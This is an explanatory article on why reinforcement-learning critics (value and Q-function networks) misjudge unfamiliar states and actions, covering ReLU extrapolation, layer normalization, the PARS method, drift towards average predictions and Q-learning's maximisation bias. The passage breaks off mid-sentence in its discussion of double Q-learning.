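# Overconfident value and Q-function networks on unfamiliar inputs, and what this means for safety

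## What does a value network estimate, and what makes it overconfident?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards for actions, without being given the correct action for each situation. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Researchers have applied the method to video games, board games and robots, and have proposed it for medical treatment and driving.

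Many of these systems contain a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, or from a particular action in that situation. The system takes the available action with the highest predicted reward. The network returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike its training data. For those inputs, the number can be badly wrong, and an ordinary network's output doesn't show this. If the error gives a harmful action the highest prediction, the system takes that action.

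### Returns and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (the program that acts) is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

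Two functions describe what an agent can expect:

V_π(s) = the expected return from state s when π chooses every action

Q_π(s,a) = the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on

The first is the value function and the second the Q-function. Averaging Q_π(s,a) over the actions that π would choose in s gives V_π(s).

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates both with a corridor of five cells, one above the other. The top and bottom cells end the episode. Entering the bottom cell pays 1 and every other move pays 0. In each of the three cells between them, s1 to s3 from the top, the agent can go up or down. The best policy is always to go down, and with γ = 0.9 the Q-function of that policy is:

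| Cell | up | down |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| s3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going down from s2 reaches the reward on the second move, so it is worth 0.9. Going up from s2 wastes two moves, so it is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going up from s1 ends the episode with no reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), both actions in s2 would be worth 1, and the agent could no longer use the Q-function to choose between them.

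Values also depend on the policy. If the agent instead chose each action by tossing a fair coin, the same equations would give s2 a value of only 0.38, with 0.60 for going down first and 0.15 for going up first.

### Learning values from other values

Nobody has to wait for the end of an episode to estimate these numbers. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

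Q_π(s,a) = E[r + γ Q_π(s′,a′)], where π chooses a′

E stands for the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. For the best possible policy, whose Q-function carries the name Q*, the next action is simply the one with the highest value:

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′

Q-learning uses the second equation as an update rule. After each observed step (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm computes the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) from its current estimates and moves Q(s,a) partway towards it. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r.

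In Murphy's worked run on the corridor, every entry starts at 0 and each update replaces the entry with its target. The first episode ends when the agent moves down from s3 into the bottom cell, which sets the entry for that move to 1. In the second episode, the agent moves from s2 to s3 and receives no reward, so the entry for s2 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the entry for s1 becomes 0.81 in the same way. The first number comes directly from a reward, but the other two come from an estimate of the next cell. Using a learner's own predictions as training targets is called bootstrapping.

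The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, runs each episode to the end and averages the observed returns. It avoids bootstrapping, but the averages are noisy and learning is often much slower.

With a table like this, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee depends heavily on the first condition. In our example, the agent doesn't go up from s3 until the third episode, and until then the table holds 0 for that move, although its true value is 0.81.

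### How a critic chooses actions

Tables stop being practical when a state is a camera image or a game screen. A neural network then takes the table's place, with weights θ that training adjusts. A network trained to approximate a value function or Q-function is a critic. (The word comes from the actor-critic methods below, but it serves for all such networks.)

The best-known early example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained on seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. It outputs one number for each legal action, and there are between 4 and 18 legal actions depending on the game. The agent usually takes the action with the largest number, but with probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. During training, ε fell from 1 to 0.1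 over the first million frames.

The program stores its experience in a replay memory, draws random steps from it, and changes the weights to shrink the squared error

(r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ_old) − Q(s,a; θ))²

where θ_old stands for an earlier version of the same weights. The resulting agents beat all previous approaches on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues point out how this differs from ordinary supervised learning, where the targets are fixed before training begins. Here they depend on the network's own weights.

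A critic that estimates V instead of Q scores only states, so an agent cannot choose an action from those scores alone. The agent must also know or predict which state each action leads to, and then compare the scores of those states. In a board game, it can work out these states from the rules. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, used a network of this type.

DQN's method of comparing all actions also fails when there are infinitely many, as with the forces that a robot can apply at its joints. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, which outputs an action directly. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the general method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The critic learns as before, except that the target becomes r + γ Q(s′,a′) with a′ supplied by the actor, so the critic estimates the Q-function of the current policy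 rather than Q*. To improve the actor, the algorithm draws states from the stored data, has the actor output an action for each, and changes the actor's weights to raise the critic's scores for those actions. This step doesn't use the actions in the stored data, so training in effect searches for actions that the critic rates highly, whether or not anyone has ever tried them.

Some actor-critic methods use a V-critic as a baseline instead. They make an action more likely when the return that followed it exceeds the critic's prediction for the state.

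### Learning with and without trials

In online reinforcement learning the agent goes on acting while it learns, and each new policy supplies fresh data. DQN is online in this sense, even though it also reuses old experience. (Methods that can learn from data collected by a different policy go by the name "off-policy", which is a separate matter from whether new data keep arriving.)

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm can't try actions and observe the results. It must learn the best policy it can from a dataset that someone else has collected, perhaps a human operator or an older program. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues give medicine as an example: a hospital has records of past treatments and their results, but it can't safely let a partly trained program experiment on patients. The program is meant to improve on the decisions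 in those records, so it must sometimes choose differently from the doctors who made them. An offline learner therefore has to estimate the results of actions that its data may not contain.

### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training data cover very thinly or not at all. Critics face two kinds of OOD input, which cause problems at different times.

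Suppose that an operator of Murphy's corridor always starts in s2 and goes down, and that a Q-learning program receives only the operator's log. Cell s1 is then an out-of-distribution (OOD) state, because it never appears in the log. Going up from s3 is an OOD action, because the program has data about s3 but none about going up from it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* that an action can be common in the dataset as a whole and still be OOD in a particular state.

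The OOD action affects training immediately. To update the value of going down from s2, the program computes 0 + 0.9 × max Q(s3,a′), where the maximum covers both actions in s3, including the one that never appears in the log. If the critic returns 3 for going up from s3, the target becomes 2.7 instead of the correct 0.9. The value of a well-documented action is then wrong because the critic misjudged an action missing from the log. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) traces the central difficulty of offline reinforcement learning to this max Q term in the loss.

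Cell s1, by contrast, enters no target, because the standard algorithms evaluate the critic only at states in the dataset. As Levine and colleagues note, unfamiliar states therefore don't affect offline training, but they cause trouble when the finished policy runs. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that researchers have neglected this half of the problem. They define it as the case where a trained policy has a positive probability of reaching a state that has probability zero in the dataset. The agent can reach such a state by taking an OOD action (going up from s2 leads straight to s1), through an unusual starting state or an unlikely outcome of a familiar action, or because of an outside disturbance, such as wind or a person in the way. The policy has had no training for that situation, so its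 next actions may carry it further from the data.

The "probability zero" criterion is too strict to be useful in practice, because two camera images are almost never identical and so nearly every state a robot meets is new. It is more useful to ask how much similar data the critic was trained on. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) takes roughly this view. It introduced the term extrapolation error for a critic's error on unfamiliar state-action pairs, and describes the size of that error as depending on the amount of similar data and on how well the network approximates. The critic can also be wrong about inputs that are rare in the data, not just those that are absent. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) observes that networks tend to fit thinly represented parts of their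 data poorly.

### Error, overestimation and overconfidence

An ordinary critic outputs one number per action, with no measure of how reliable that number is. It may output 0.5 because the training data contain ten thousand trials of the action and half of them gave a reward of 1, or because the data contain no trials and the network's weights happened to yield 0.5. DQN treats these two cases identically, and so does an actor that follows a critic's scores. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the fault as selecting actions "without consideration of the accuracy of the estimate".

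In the first sense of overconfidence, a system acts on an estimate as if it were more reliable than it is. A plain critic outputs an estimate with no measure of confidence, so the fault lies in how the system uses that estimate. In the second sense, a system that also computes a margin of error is overconfident when that margin is too small for the errors it makes.

Neither kind of overconfidence is the same as overestimation, which is an estimated value above the true one. Suppose a critic in the corridor has every value right except that it returns 0.6 instead of 0.9 for going down from s2. It overestimates nothing relative to Q*. But 0.6 is less than the 0.73 for going up, so the agent goes up to s1, correctly goes down again, and shuttles between the two cells forever without collecting any reward. The agent loses the entire return because it used one underestimate without allowing for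 error. Conversely, a critic that returns 1.2 for a true value of 0.9 overestimates, but the system need not be called overconfident if the critic gives a realistic error margin of 0.4 and the agent takes it into account.

Researchers sometimes call value estimates "overconfident" when they mean that the values are too high, as Gulcehre and colleagues do when they write of "overconfident estimates". This usage has some basis. Extrapolation error can go in either direction, as Fujimoto and colleagues say, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is more likely to pick one whose estimate is too high.

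A margin of error for a critic has to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. More data would reduce this uncertainty, unlike the randomness of a fair coin flip. The most common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task, using different random starting weights or different samples of the data, and measure how much they disagree. Designers can then steer a policy away from actions on which the networks disagree. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that do this with several learned models of the environment, penalizing actions on which the models disagree.

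Disagreement between networks measures uncertainty only if the networks make different mistakes. Five critics might estimate the value of going down from s2 at between 0.58 and 0.62. Their spread of 0.04 suggests a dependable estimate, yet all five are about 0.3 too low. A rule that intervenes only when the spread exceeds 0.1 would let the agent keep shuttling.

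## What does a neural network predict where it has no data?

In the corridor, the table kept its starting value of 0 for a move until the agent tried it. A neural network instead computes every output with the same weights, so fitting the recorded actions also determines its predictions for the unrecorded ones. For the most common kind of network, simple algebra shows what many of those predictions look like.

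### Straight pieces

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so relu(z) = max(0, z). The last layer normally has no activation function.

Take a critic whose only input is the force a that a robot applies at a joint, and which has two hidden units:

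Q(a) = 0.5 relu(a + 0.3) + 1.5 relu(a − 0.1)

Below a = −0.3, both units and the critic output 0. Between −0.3 and 0.1, only the first unit is active, and Q rises with slope 0.5. Above 0.1, both units are active and the formula simplifies to Q(a) = 2a. The function bends only at −0.3 and 0.1.

Suppose that the training data contain forces from −0.5 to 0.5 and that the critic fits them perfectly. At the edge of the data its value is 1.0 and its slope is 2. The robot can apply forces up to 1.0, and for that force the critic returns 2.0, twice the highest value in the data. The true value might be 2.0. It might also be 1.1, if extra force soon stops helping, or −5, if that much force breaks the joint. The training data are the same in all three cases, so the prediction is too. (With a downward slope at the edge, the critic could just as easily underestimate a strong push that works well.)

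*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains why larger networks behave the same way. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive for a given input. While the pattern of active units stays the same, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. These functions apply in finitely many convex regions with flat sides. A straight path that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so a ray from the origin must eventually stay in one region. From there, the network's output changes linearly with distance along the ray.

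### How soon the line starts

This argument doesn't establish where the last bend lies. The output of a critic with further bends at 0.7 and 0.9 would also become straight eventually, but it could turn downwards before 1.0.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what happens closer to the data. They proved that, for a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant that depends on the training data and the ray's direction. The distance needed to get within ε of that constant grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The proof assumes an idealised setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns in infinitely small steps.

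The predictions of real networks seem to become linear even sooner. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A rough intuition is that a bend beyond the last data point doesn't affect the training error, so training does nothing to create one there.

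A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is nearly straight along rays from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well only if the training data surrounded the origin in every direction. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or when some inputs always had the same sign. This condition is hard to meet when training a critic. For example, if a driver always brakes gently on wet roads, the log contains no hard braking on wet roads, and the critic has to estimate its value from other combinations of braking and road conditions.

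In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on points from a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the data, each network typically continued the trend near the edge, so predictions for the sine wave depend on where in the wave the data stopped.

### High confidence far from the data

The best-known result of this kind is that a classifier can approach certainty about an input's class as the input moves farther along a ray, whether or not the input looks anything like that class. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. If there are two classes, with scores of 2t and t at distance t along the ray, the probability of the first class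 is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10.

Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost any input x, the probability of some class approaches 1 as one multiplies x by larger and larger numbers. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients on the inputs within any linear region. They consider this condition very weak because an ordinary trained network would hardly ever violate it. The more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. They point out that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Where it does apply, dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, doesn't help because the gap between the scores still grows without limit.

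This overconfidence comes from the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the training data, these networks give every class about the same probability.

Only part of the theorem carries over to critics. Far enough along any ray, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line, whatever that output represents, so a critic's estimate goes to plus or minus infinity unless the line's slope is zero. But a critic has no softmax and outputs no probabilities, so its output can't indicate high confidence the way a classifier's does. The limit on inputs matters here too. If forces range from −1 to 1, we need to know how wrong the critic is at 1, and a theorem about infinite distance doesn't quantify that error.

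### Where critics put their highest estimates

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduces an algorithm called PARS, examines this question in critics trained on standard offline datasets. It distinguishes OOD actions that lie between recorded actions from those that lie outside them. If the log for a state contains forces of 0.1 and 0.5, the critic can interpolate to estimate the value of 0.3 but must extrapolate for 0.9. With several joints, the boundary between the two cases is set by the convex hull of the recorded actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

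The experiment trained a critic and then searched for the actions with the highest predicted values. The training targets used only the next action recorded in the log, so errors in the critic's values for untried actions couldn't enter the targets and grow during training. The table gives the average size of the highest-valued actions over five training runs, as a fraction of the largest possible size. The last column is for critics with layer normalization, a network modification described below.

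| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Same, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium (one-legged robot) | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| pen-cloned (robot hand) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse (four-legged robot, small maze) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse (same robot, very large maze) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An action of size 0.99 has almost every joint at its limit. Linear extrapolation would produce such actions, because a linear function over a box of allowed actions has its maximum at a corner. The problem gets worse with more joints, since a rising trend along any one of them is enough to move the chosen action away from the data.

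The table contains no true values to compare with the estimates, so it doesn't prove that these actions are bad. In some control problems, full force is the best action. But the recorded actions in hopper-medium average only 0.62, so the actions the critic rates highest there lie well outside most of its training data. It would also be a strange coincidence if full force were best in all four tasks.

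A second experiment in the PARS paper shows this extrapolation, using a test adapted from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023). The target function is a cone, y = c√(x₁² + x₂²), where c is a scaling factor. Both inputs can range from −1 to 1, but the training data cover only a disc of radius 0.5 around the origin. The highest value in the data is therefore 0.5c, at the edge of the disc. The output of a three-layer ReLU network keeps rising outside the disc, reaching far higher values at the corners of the input square than any in the data.

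The paper describes this as catastrophic overestimation. That seems too strong for this function, because a cone is straight along rays from the origin. If the formula also held outside the disc, the correct value at a corner would be 1.41c, and a network that kept rising would be roughly right. The test shows that the network continues the trend, but not whether this is a mistake. The paper argues more convincingly that an offline learner can't tell from its data whether the trend continues, so it should keep its estimates outside the data below its best estimate inside, and choose among actions for which it has evidence.

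### Layer normalization

Layer normalization is a simple change that prevents the unlimited growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs from each output and divides the results by the outputs' standard deviation. (Most versions then apply a scale and a shift learned in training.) The outputs (1, 2, 6) become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), and so do (10, 20, 60). Because this removes the outputs' overall size and keeps only their pattern, later layers receive numbers of about the same size however extreme the input was.

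Ball and colleagues use this to derive a limit on what a critic can output. Write Q = w·relu(ψ), where ψ is the normalized output of the last hidden layer and w holds the weights of the final layer. Then

|Q| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because ReLU can only shorten a vector, and the third treats the normalized vector as having length at most 1. With the ordinary definition its length is √n for a layer of n units, so the bound is √n‖w‖, but either way it doesn't depend on the state or the action.

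Ziomek and colleagues prove a related result for infinitely wide networks. Without layer normalization, there are training sets for which the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit. A single normalized layer anywhere in the network prevents this for every training set. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization also prevents the arbitrarily high confidence that Hein and colleagues found in classifiers. Batch normalization doesn't, because it limits scores only on the training set.

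Adding layer normalization often helps in practice. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural similarity, then tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks explained 31% of the variation without layer normalization and 50% with it, although they did about equally well on small proteins. Ball and colleagues found that layer normalization stopped critics' estimates from growing out of control during training on a mixture of old and new data. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it made training faster and more stable on two robot datasets, with three runs each. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) reports that on two online tasks, layer normalization could replace the slowly updated second copy of the weights that many algorithms need for stability.

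But even with an upper limit on every estimate, a critic can still rate untried actions above recorded ones. If a critic has 256 units in its last hidden layer and a final weight vector of length 0.5, the bound is √256 × 0.5 = 8. If the best recorded action has a value of 1.0, the critic can return 3 for an untried action, well below the bound, and the agent will prefer that action. Even an estimate of 1.1 would be enough. An agent that compares actions needs them in the right order, and the bound doesn't affect the order. This explains the last column of the table, where layer normalization left the highest-valued actions almost exactly where they were. On the cone, it flattened the growth, but the estimates outside the disc were still higher than those inside.

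### The two remedies in PARS

PARS keeps layer normalization and adds two changes that push the outside estimates down.

The first method is to multiply every reward by a large constant, such as 100. True values grow by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The network's outputs start near 0 and rise as training fits them to positive targets. Each update for a recorded action also changes the outputs for other actions, and the change is larger for actions the network represents similarly. Larger targets make small differences between inputs matter more, which forces the network to represent inputs in finer detail. It then represents recorded and untried actions less similarly, so updates that raise the outputs for recorded actions leave those for untried actions close to 0.

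The PARS paper checks this explanation on the cone. It takes a point near the edge of the disc and measures how strongly an update there would affect the rest of the square. With c = 1, the effect reaches far outside the disc. With c = 100, it is much weaker, and the estimates outside the disc fall below those inside. Scaling the rewards without layer normalization doesn't do this.

The second change also trains the critic on made-up actions that the robot can't perform. If the allowed forces run from −1 to 1, these actions use forces 100 or 1,000 times larger. Their target value is the lowest possible return, r_min/(1 − γ), which is the return from receiving the smallest reward forever. The critic's estimates must then fall somewhere between the data and these actions. The gap is deliberately large because performance was worse when the made-up actions were close to the allowed range and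 disturbed estimates there.

PARS did well on 28 offline datasets, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level or, in the mazes, a perfect success rate. It averaged 81.6 on eight maze datasets, against 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods and 20.5 for TD3+BC, the actor-critic method PARS builds on. Its gains were small with the robot hand (79.9 against 75.0) and on walking and running tasks (77.3 against 76.3). It also did well when training continued with 300,000 steps of fresh experience, and removing the made-up examples then made learning unstable.

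These scores are only indirect evidence about extrapolation. PARS also uses 4 to 10 critics, partly to correct errors on untried actions that lie between recorded ones. Reward scaling with layer normalization also raised the score of IQL, a method that never evaluates untried actions during training, from 13.3 to 36.6 in one very large maze. The made-up examples added almost nothing there. Some of the benefit of reward scaling must therefore come from a better fit to the recorded actions, as the paper suggests.

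Reward scaling has another limit that matters for safety. It leaves the estimates for untried actions near 0, which is low only if the recorded actions have positive values. In a task that consists mostly of penalties, the recorded actions might be worth −20, so an untried action with an estimate near 0 would look like the best one available. The paper recommends adjusting the rewards until they are positive overall, but adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when some episodes last longer than others.

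### Drifting towards the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions for images and text moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This differs from the evidence so far, which suggests that networks continue the trend at the edge of their data. The constant was close to what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that had to ignore its input. This is the average of the training targets under squared error, the usual choice for critics, and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier.

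They tested this on eight datasets, with three different loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of objects that appeared only in photographs in the training data, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more accurately this model could do so, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the constant.

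Kang and colleagues explain this by how signals pass through the network's layers. Training inputs produce internal signals that line up with the directions the next layer's weights respond to. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they shrink as they pass through each layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input. The researchers computed the output that the biases alone would produce in trained networks and found that it closely matched the optimal constant.

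Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. Predictions for these moved away from the constant, and the internal signals grew instead of shrinking. The second is a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blur moved its estimates towards the average, as expected, but speckled noise raised them. The researchers guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

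All of this concerns supervised learning. A critic learns by bootstrapping from its own estimates, so the average its predictions might drift towards can be wrong and can change during training. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work.

### When to expect which

The two patterns can occur in the same network. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues uses ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers, and assumes inputs of length at most 1. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, apart from a final constant. So the output still grows along each ray, even though it is small in most unfamiliar directions. The network tends to continue the trend when an input is a more extreme version of a familiar one, and to predict something close to the average when an input lacks the features it responds to.

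The number of inputs affects which case is more common. A hopper's action consists of three numbers. The network has learned to respond to each, and in an unfamiliar action those numbers are usually larger or smaller than the recorded ones. An image has thousands of pixels, each limited to a fixed range, and noise or blur mostly destroys familiar features. Ziomek and colleagues offer a similar theoretical reason. In very high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles, so the conditions that guarantee runaway growth in their theorem are unlikely to hold.

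How the input is chosen also matters. Camera noise doesn't depend on the critic's weights, but an actor is trained to output actions that the critic scores highly. People construct adversarial inputs in a similar way, and those are one of the cases where Kang and colleagues saw predictions move away from the average. In an unfamiliar room, the critic of a camera-equipped robot could therefore give estimates that are near the average in general but too high for the actions its actor selects. This is a conjecture, as neither Kang and colleagues nor the PARS paper tests such a critic.

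### Why an average is not a cautious estimate

Kang and colleagues show a case where predictions that drift to the average are safer than predictions that rise without limit. Their network predicts the reward for each possible answer about a picture. A correct label earns 1, a wrong label earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten classes, the average reward for giving any particular label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. On very noisy pictures, the predictions approach −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures never did.

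This works because the average for each label covers all the pictures, including the many for which that label is wrong. If the log instead came from an operator who gives the right label 95% of the time, the average reward for a label when the operator chose it would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75. On pictures that it couldn't recognise, a network trained on that log would drift towards predicting 0.75 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it would guess.

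A critic can also overestimate unfamiliar states. Suppose a delivery robot's log comes from careful driving, and the values of its states average 0.7. The robot must choose between a crowded corridor, which is common in the log and which the critic correctly values at 0.4, and the top of a staircase, which never appears in the log. If the staircase's true value is −5 and the critic predicts the average of 0.7, its estimate is 5.7 too high and exceeds the corridor's value, so the robot heads for the stairs. Careful operators avoid dangerous places, so their data contain few bad outcomes, which raises the average that the critic predicts for unfamiliar states.

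## Why does training turn random errors into overestimates?

A critic can err in either direction on unfamiliar inputs, but Q-learning tends to overestimate even if the errors initially average zero, because training selects the largest estimates and copies them into the targets for other estimates. In a neural network, raising an estimate can also raise its own target by even more, in which case the values grow without limit.

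### Taking the largest estimate

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Three of the four equally likely combinations contain at least one estimate of 1, so the larger estimate averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, even though each estimate averages 0. Q-learning uses the larger estimate in its target, so the target is too high on average.

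Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a more general case. A state has n actions with the same true value. The errors of their estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. (Here ε is the largest possible error, not DQN's exploration rate.)

To find the average of the largest error, first rescale each error e to y = (e + ε)/(2ε), which lies between 0 and 1. The largest y is below a number t only if all n of them are, and the probability of that is tⁿ. The density is the derivative, n tⁿ⁻¹, so the average of the largest y is

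∫₀¹ t · n tⁿ⁻¹ dt = n/(n + 1)

Converting back with e = 2εy − ε gives

E[largest error] = 2εn/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions (n = 5) and ε = 1, this is 4/6, or about 0.67. It is 0.33 with two actions and 0.89 with 18, the most in any of DQN's Atari games.

The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value. It disappears when one action is so much better than the rest that no error can make another look best. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and a small one in board games, where few moves are good.

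They also concede that a network's errors are generally not independent. If every action in a state had the same error, taking the maximum would not increase it. But the bias can occur without independence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) assume only that the errors of m equally good actions sum to zero and that their mean square is a positive number C. The largest error is then at least √(C/(m − 1)). For five actions and C = 1, this lower bound is 0.5, and it is reached when four estimates are 0.5 too high and the fifth is 2 too low.

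Overestimates can arise even without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a sample of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The largest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which matched every sampled value exactly, made the overestimation worse because it was less accurate between the sampled states.

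Unfamiliar actions increase the bias because their errors are larger. Suppose a state has five equally good actions, one well recorded with a correct estimate and four unrecorded with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. An unrecorded action gets the highest estimate unless the critic underestimates all four, which happens only 1 time in 16. On average, the highest estimate is 0.61 too high. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect for continuous actions, where the favoured action's estimated value exceeds the truth by more when the errors vary more. Training the actor in actor-critic methods to raise the critic's scores has much the same effect, even though these methods don't compute a maximum.

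### Passing the error back

An overestimate doesn't stay in one state, because it becomes part of the target for the action that led there. Write c for the average error of the maximum. An update from a state whose values are otherwise correct adds γc to the target. If those values already contain a bias b, the new bias is γ(b + c). Repeated over many steps, the bias approaches the number that this rule leaves unchanged:

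b = γ(b + c), so b = γc/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.67, the limit is 0.9 × 0.67/0.1 ≈ 6. With γ = 0.99, it is about 66. This assumes that every state has five equally good actions and that the network adds new errors at every step to those already in the target.

A bias of the same size everywhere would be harmless, since the agent only compares values. But this one grows with distance from the reward. Suppose that an episode ends with a reward of 1, there are no other rewards, and the critic has learned the value of the last move correctly. The values along the best path are then as follows, with γ = 0.9:

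| Moves to the reward | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 4.06 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 5.32 |

The estimates are in the wrong order. An agent that compared them would prefer to be 20 moves from the reward rather than one.

Thrun and Schwartz derive that this reversal occurs if γ > 1/(1 + c), because the average estimate for the second-last move, γ(1 + c), then exceeds 1. With c = 0.67, any discount factor above 0.6 is too high. Much smaller errors can also cause the reversal. If ε is 0.1, a tenth of the reward, then c is 0.067, and the reversal occurs at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.9. In long tasks, even smaller errors can cause problems, because true values far from the reward differ very little from one step to the next. For a path of 60 moves with five actions each, Thrun and Schwartz calculate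 that learning is likely to fail if ε exceeds about 0.009, whatever the discount factor.

These are worst cases, but the same researchers saw similar failures in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They tried six kinds of function approximator. Even with the best one, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried. With one of the less successful networks, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in this task could be higher than 1.

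DQN shows the same bias on a larger scale. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its average estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents collected, and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Pong, DQN slightly overestimated its returns but still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates grew enormously.

### Two critics instead of one

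The bias arises because the same errors influence both which action has the highest estimate and what that estimate is. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010 for tables, separates the two roles. It trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and assigns each piece of experience at random to one of them. When Q₁ is due for an update, the target is

r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

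The roles are reversed for Q₂. An action may rank highest because Q₁ overestimates it, but if the critics' errors are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. In the example with five equally good actions, the average error falls from 0.67 to 0.

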